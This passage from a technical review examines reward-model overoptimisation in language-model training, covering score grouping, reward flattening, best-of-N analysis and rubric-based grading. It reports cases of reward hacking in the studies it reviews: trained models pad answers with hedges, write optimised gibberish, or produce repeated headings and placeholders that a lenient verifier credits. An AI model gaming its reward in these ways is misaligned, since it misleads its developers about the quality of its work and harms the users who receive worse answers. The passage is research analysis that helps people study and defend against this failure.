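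To address this, Viswanathan and colleagues group answers with similar scores and give every answer in a group the same reward. They estimate how uncertain each score is by scoring the answer four times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's activity. If two scores probably differ by less than a chosen margin, the answers may share a group. The groups receive the rewards 1, 2, 3 and so on, in order of average score. For the Skywork models the margin is 10 points, which corresponds to odds of 22,000 to 1 under the Bradley-Terry model. They chose the margins using only 13 handwritten prompts.

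They tested the method with a bias they had built into the reward model. In 80% of its training pairs, a correct answer beat an incorrect one. In the other 20%, the two answers were equally correct or equally wrong, and the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly", won. Language models trained on the raw scores first became more accurate, then filled their answers with hedges and became less accurate. Models trained on grouped scores hedged less and stayed accurate.

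The reward model learned its preference for hedging from its training data, so this exploitation occurs inside the training distribution. The error is also systematic enough for the language model to learn. Averaging the four dropout scores, which would reduce random error, brought almost no improvement on a separate benchmark of equally good answers.

Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well when hedging accounted for 10% of the pairs but failed badly when it accounted for 20%. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that clipping sacrificed accuracy. This could happen if hedging alone can bring an answer to the ceiling, because being correct then adds nothing to the reward. The log-sigmoid reward and PAR could fail in the same way, though more gradually.

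Grouping improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, which covered four real reward models, three benchmarks and two settings of β. The paper reports no significant losses in the other 14. In one of those, the MATH score fell from 51.6% to 33.4%, but one of the three runs had failed, which made the results too variable for the drop to count as significant.

Even with grouping, the optimised gibberish would have had its own group at the top, unless dropout made its scores extremely uncertain. It outscored GPT-5's answers by an average of 26 points, far more than the 10-point margin.

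### What a change of scale cannot do

None of these formulas looks at the answer. If a transformation is strictly increasing, as the log-sigmoid and PAR with one reference answer are, the answer that ranked first before it still ranks first afterwards. Best-of-N therefore selects exactly the same answer. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, put this in a formula for the expected quality of the selected answer,

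V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du,

where u runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the starting model's answers that score lower, and Q(u) is the average quality at that rank. The scores themselves do not appear. If quality falls as N grows, it is because Q falls near the top, and the remedies are a smaller N or a different ranking. Gui and colleagues found such falls to be rare in public data with 32 answers per prompt, and confined to code generation.

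Best-of-N in effect optimises a flattened reward. *BOND* (2024) points out that its results match those of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when the reward is log u, the logarithm of the chance of outscoring a random answer from the starting model. This reward can't exceed zero, however high the score. β is then 1/(N − 1) by the formula above, so a large N is equivalent to a very small β. In the invented example, best-of-N at N = 10,000 selected exploits almost every time, even though the reward was bounded.

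One way a transformation can change which answer best-of-N picks is by creating ties, as a fixed ceiling does. If best-of-N picks at random among the tied answers, an exploit is only one candidate among many. In the invented example, choosing at random from the top 15% of scores gives an average quality of about 1.2, and 0.7% of the choices are exploits. But the ceiling has to be low enough, because if only scores above 3 tie, 38% of the tied answers are exploits.

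The other exception is a sum of scores from several reward models. Suppose one answer is 10 points above the reference for helpfulness and 3 points below it for harmlessness, while another is 2 points above on both. The raw totals are 7 and 4, so the first answer ranks higher. The log-sigmoid totals are −3.05 and −0.25, so the second ranks higher. Wang and colleagues found that summing transformed helpfulness and harmlessness scores improved best-of-N as well as reinforcement learning. An exploit can then lose because another reward model gives it a low score, although flattening alone would not have identified it.

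Ranking an exploit below a sound answer requires information that the score doesn't contain, such as a measure of how unusual the answer is or a rubric for grading it.

The success of flattening is also poor evidence about why high scores are unreliable. Flattening should help whether the top scores belong to exploits or are merely noisier than the rest. It can help even if the scores are perfect, because most of these experiments measured success by win rate, which counts a narrow win the same as an overwhelming one. PAR's reward matches this measure, since it is the reward model's estimate of the chance of beating the starting model's answer.

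A more informative experiment would compare raw and flattened rewards at the same KL divergence and measure average quality on a scale that doesn't level off. If the reward model's errors were normally distributed, independent of quality and constant in variance, no transformation of the raw scores could improve on them in this comparison. Wang and colleagues did match their language models by KL divergence, but they counted wins instead of measuring average quality on such a scale.

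## Improving the grading of the best answers instead

Flattening the reward removes real differences between answers along with false ones. An alternative is to keep the differences and make the grader more accurate among the best answers. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supports this approach with a theorem about which grading errors do the most damage.

### Why errors among the best answers cost the most

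Zhang and colleagues assume that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 among the starting model's answers, which amounts to measuring it by rank. The proxy score is a function f of quality. They also assume that f only rearranges the scores, so that proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 too. The expected quality of the optimal model is then

∫ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du,

where u runs from 0 to 1 and f⁻¹(u) is the quality of the answers that score u. The KL divergence depends only on how the scores are distributed. Since f doesn't change that distribution, β alone determines the divergence, and graders with different errors can be compared fairly at the same β.

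Because of the factor e^(u/β), errors near the top lower expected quality exponentially more. At β = 0.1, reversing the order of the best tenth of answers lowers it by about 0.01, which is e^9 (roughly 8,100) times the loss of about a millionth from reversing the worst tenth.

Zhang and colleagues call these cases "top c% wrong" and "worst c% wrong". The table shows the expected quality their formula gives for several graders, as a percentile of the starting model's answers.

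| Grader | β = 0.1 | β = 0.03 | β near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers ranked correctly | 90 | 97 | 100 |
| Worst 10% reversed | 90 | 97 | 100 |
| Best 10% reversed | 89 | 92 | 90 |
| Best 50% reversed | 60 | 53 | 50 |
| Best 10% ranked correctly, the rest reversed | 64 | 94 | 100 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors among high-quality answers, and that ranking those answers correctly is enough to guide training. The last row supports the second conclusion, but only when optimisation is fairly strong. With the best 10% reversed, the win rate peaks at about 92.5% and settles at 90%, so their claim that it "collapses" when the best answers are misranked is overstated. The result would be worse than a random answer only if the grader reversed the order of more than half of all answers.

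### What the theorem leaves out

In this model, the score depends only on quality, so two equally good answers always get the same score. Real reward models can give equally good answers very different scores. In the gibberish experiment, random tokens and optimised gibberish were both worthless, but the random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers and the optimised gibberish scored far above them. The theorem allows a worthless answer to outscore every good one only if all equally worthless answers do so too.

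The "top c% wrong" case, in which the grader can't distinguish excellent answers from very good ones, is also much milder than exploitation. If the ranking of the best 10% is reversed, even unlimited optimisation ends with answers at the 90th percentile, which are still good.

The formula also covers exploitation if we replace f⁻¹(u) with the average quality of all answers that score u. Errors near the top still carry exponentially more weight. Suppose worthless answers hold the top 0.1% of scores and the grader ranks everything else correctly. At β = 0.1, expected quality is at the 89th percentile, the same as when the grader reverses the order of the best 10% of answers. But it falls to the 37th percentile at β = 0.001 and approaches zero as β shrinks further.

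The same model gives a rough estimate of how much quality is lost by discounting. Suppose a developer caps the reward so that the top 10% of scores tie, and optimises until the language model writes only those answers. Their average quality is at the 95th percentile whether the grader ranked them correctly or in reverse, and at the 94th if they include the worthless 0.1%. Without the cap, quality would be at the 100th percentile if the grader ranked the answers correctly, the 90th if it ranked them in reverse, and 0 if they included the worthless ones. Capping therefore loses five percentile points if the grader is right, and prevents nearly all the loss if there are exploits. Those five points could matter a great deal, because percentiles don't show how much better the very best answers are.

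Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model a judge's score as true quality plus an exploitable bias that depends on the response, plus noise. To test this, they added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Language models learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting 68 to 478 steps into training. The researchers suspect that the feature was too rare in the other two settings for the language model to discover it.

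Theory supports that explanation. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied simplified language models trained for a limited time, whereas the theorem in *Chasing the Tail* assumes that training reaches its optimum. They proved that scoring an output wrongly hardly matters if the starting model is unlikely enough to write it, though the maximum starting probability their proof allows shrinks exponentially with training time. They agree that errors on low-scoring outputs are usually harmless. But accuracy on the highest-scoring outputs isn't all that matters, because they also found that mediocre outputs can hold up training for a long time if the starting model writes them often.

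### Grading with a rubric

The starting model rarely writes excellent answers, so a developer who wants to train a reward model on them has to get them elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger language models, but this did little for a conventional reward model. For health questions, they first trained the reward model on pairs of answers from the starting model, and GPT-4.1 picked the better answer in each pair. A language model optimised against this reward model won 26.8% of comparisons with a stronger model. Adding an equal number of pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the score on HealthBench, a test graded against physicians' criteria, stayed at 0.30. They suspect that the reward model had learned superficial features that the judge favoured.

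They therefore used rubrics. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, each with a weight wᵢ. A language model called the verifier decides whether an answer meets each criterion, giving Vᵢ = 1 or 0, and the reward is

Σ wᵢVᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

This reward can't exceed 1, and a developer can see exactly which criteria an answer met. Zhang and colleagues expect quirks of the stronger models' style not to affect it, because the criteria concern only what makes an answer good.

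The drawback is that good answers often tie. To separate them, GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the verifier scores a pool of answers with it. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring answers and turns their differences into new or sharper criteria. The scoring and comparison repeat with the revised rubric, so each round focuses on the best answers found so far.

In one example, two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly diagnose a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes, and both score 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 adds a criterion that the answer must call for urgent imaging, which only one of them does. With the revised rubric, they score 25 and 22 out of 27. One point of the three-point gap comes from another new criterion, which credits the better answer for noting that other cranial nerves may be affected. The printed answer doesn't mention this, so either the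 paper shortened it or the verifier wrongly awarded the point.

### Results of refining the rubrics

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and used GPT-4.1 to judge its answers against those of Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" ones from 16 leading models.

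| Training method | General win rate | Health win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.2% | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| Imitating the great answers | 35.9% | 25.8% | 0.300 |
| First rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

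Refinement clearly raised the win rate, from 31.3% to 39.7% on general prompts and from 21.7% to 34.4% on health prompts. With 1,000 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the benefit of diversity is less certain than the overall gain. The rubric format alone did not consistently help. Training with the first rubrics gave a lower win rate than imitating the great answers on the general and health prompts in the table, but a higher one on finance prompts (37.2% compared with 26.0%). On health prompts, the first rubrics also did worse than the conventional reward model.

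In longer runs on health and finance prompts, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell quickly with the initial rubrics or rubrics refined on a single pair of answers. Both measures stayed high for much longer with rubrics refined on diverse answers, but overoptimisation still appeared late in training.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both so that disagreements between writer and judge wouldn't obscure the effect of refinement. But a rubric that matched GPT-4.1's preferences more closely would raise the win rate even if people didn't prefer the resulting answers. The HealthBench gains are a partial check because physicians wrote that benchmark's criteria, though HealthBench also grades with rubrics and may reward the same kinds of padding.

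Zhang and colleagues measured how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. On answers from the stronger Qwen3-8B, agreement rose from 40.3% with the first rubrics to 49.2% with four great pairs and 47.9% with diverse ones. On answers from the starting model, it rose only from 66.2% to about 69% and 70%. This fits their claim that refinement mainly improves the grading of the best answers. But they counted ties as errors, so a rubric could gain accuracy by breaking ties at random. The training results make it unlikely that this explains the whole gain. The refined rubrics still failed to identify the answer GPT-4.1 preferred in about half of the Qwen3-8B pairs.

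### When the training judge and a stronger judge disagree

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked rubric training with a judge that was not used in the training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical prompts, each with a rubric of about 30 criteria, and used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on difficult HealthBench questions, and both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers against the same criteria.

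Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. The stronger judge's score fell much more steeply on science prompts, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. Late in training, answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

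A judge that is too generous by a constant amount would not produce this pattern. Random mistakes at a fixed rate would not produce it either, because the language model would have nothing to learn from them. By step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted 41.5% of the medical criteria when the stronger judge rejected them, and made the opposite error on only 2.5%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that, on answers from an untrained model, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. The two studies used different questions and reference judges, but the gap is large enough to suggest that training had pushed the language model towards answers the verifier overrated.

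These errors look like ordinary grading mistakes rather than failures on unfamiliar text. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a requirement. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in the rest it accepted a related but different point. These proportions hardly changed during training, although the number of errors grew. The language model was giving the verifier more opportunities to make the same kinds of mistakes. If unfamiliar text were the cause, we would expect new kinds of mistakes as the answers became stranger.

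### Changing the rubric during training

Yang and colleagues tried to make shortcuts less reliable. At each training step, they dropped a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria and calculated the reward from the rest. They scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the same criteria, so the rewards remained comparable.

Dropping criteria makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on a single criterion, but it doesn't lower the expected reward for a shortcut relative to other answers. Suppose one answer is 6 points above average on one criterion, while another is 1 point above average on each of six. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers keep an average advantage of 3 points, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first answer and about 1.2 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise makes models learn narrow shortcuts more slowly, though they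 present this as intuition, not an established mechanism. The noise would equally slow a model in learning to meet a single essential requirement.

With half the criteria dropped, the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical prompts and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science prompts. The peak score hardly changed on medical prompts and rose by about two points on science prompts. Scores still fell after peaking, by 16.4 points on science prompts, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping training near the peak would have worked better than continuing with or without dropout.

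The medical gains are less secure than the science gains because almost every setting was run only once. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts. With half the criteria dropped, one run averaged 26.2% and a second run with the same settings averaged 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout.

Many rubrics also state the same requirement more than once. If three criteria repeat it and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group together, which added 0.8 to 2.8 points to the stronger judge's score. The 2.8 comes from the same medical setting, where comparing the earlier pair of runs instead would give a loss of 1.1 points.

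Yang and colleagues also tested giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a prompt's answers. The aim is similar to that of refining a rubric until it distinguishes the best answers, but the method did slightly worse than ordinary training, at 27.0%. If the verifier is easy to fool, the criteria that separate answers may be the ones the model has learned to game in some of them. But the difference is small enough to be chance, and they did not test rubrics refined on excellent answers.

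### Accurate verdicts on an incomplete rubric

A better verifier solves part of the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

But the answers could still get worse. When the stronger judges used the rubric, they preferred the answers of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without a rubric, they preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Independent error can't make optimised answers worse than the starting model's, so if the judgments made without a rubric are right, the decline came from exploitation or damage from training.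 Explicit criteria and a bounded score therefore don't prevent exploitation by themselves.

A likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses this by combining the rubric score with the share of an answer's content that is both necessary and correct.

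Adding up the criteria also lets easy points make up for missing an essential one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this on medical questions. Training a 4-billion-parameter model raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for appropriate advice fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The HealthBench gains in *Chasing the Tail* are therefore weaker evidence of better answers. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The incentive was visible before training, since naming one more relevant item in an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

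Shortening the answers by 42% didn't restore their appropriateness. It helped more to group the rubric's criteria, so that an answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Appropriateness rose to 36.8 and the HealthBench score to 35.0, but the advice was still less appropriate than the untrained model's. Because the reward adds up the credit from each group, a model can also make up for failing one group by satisfying others.
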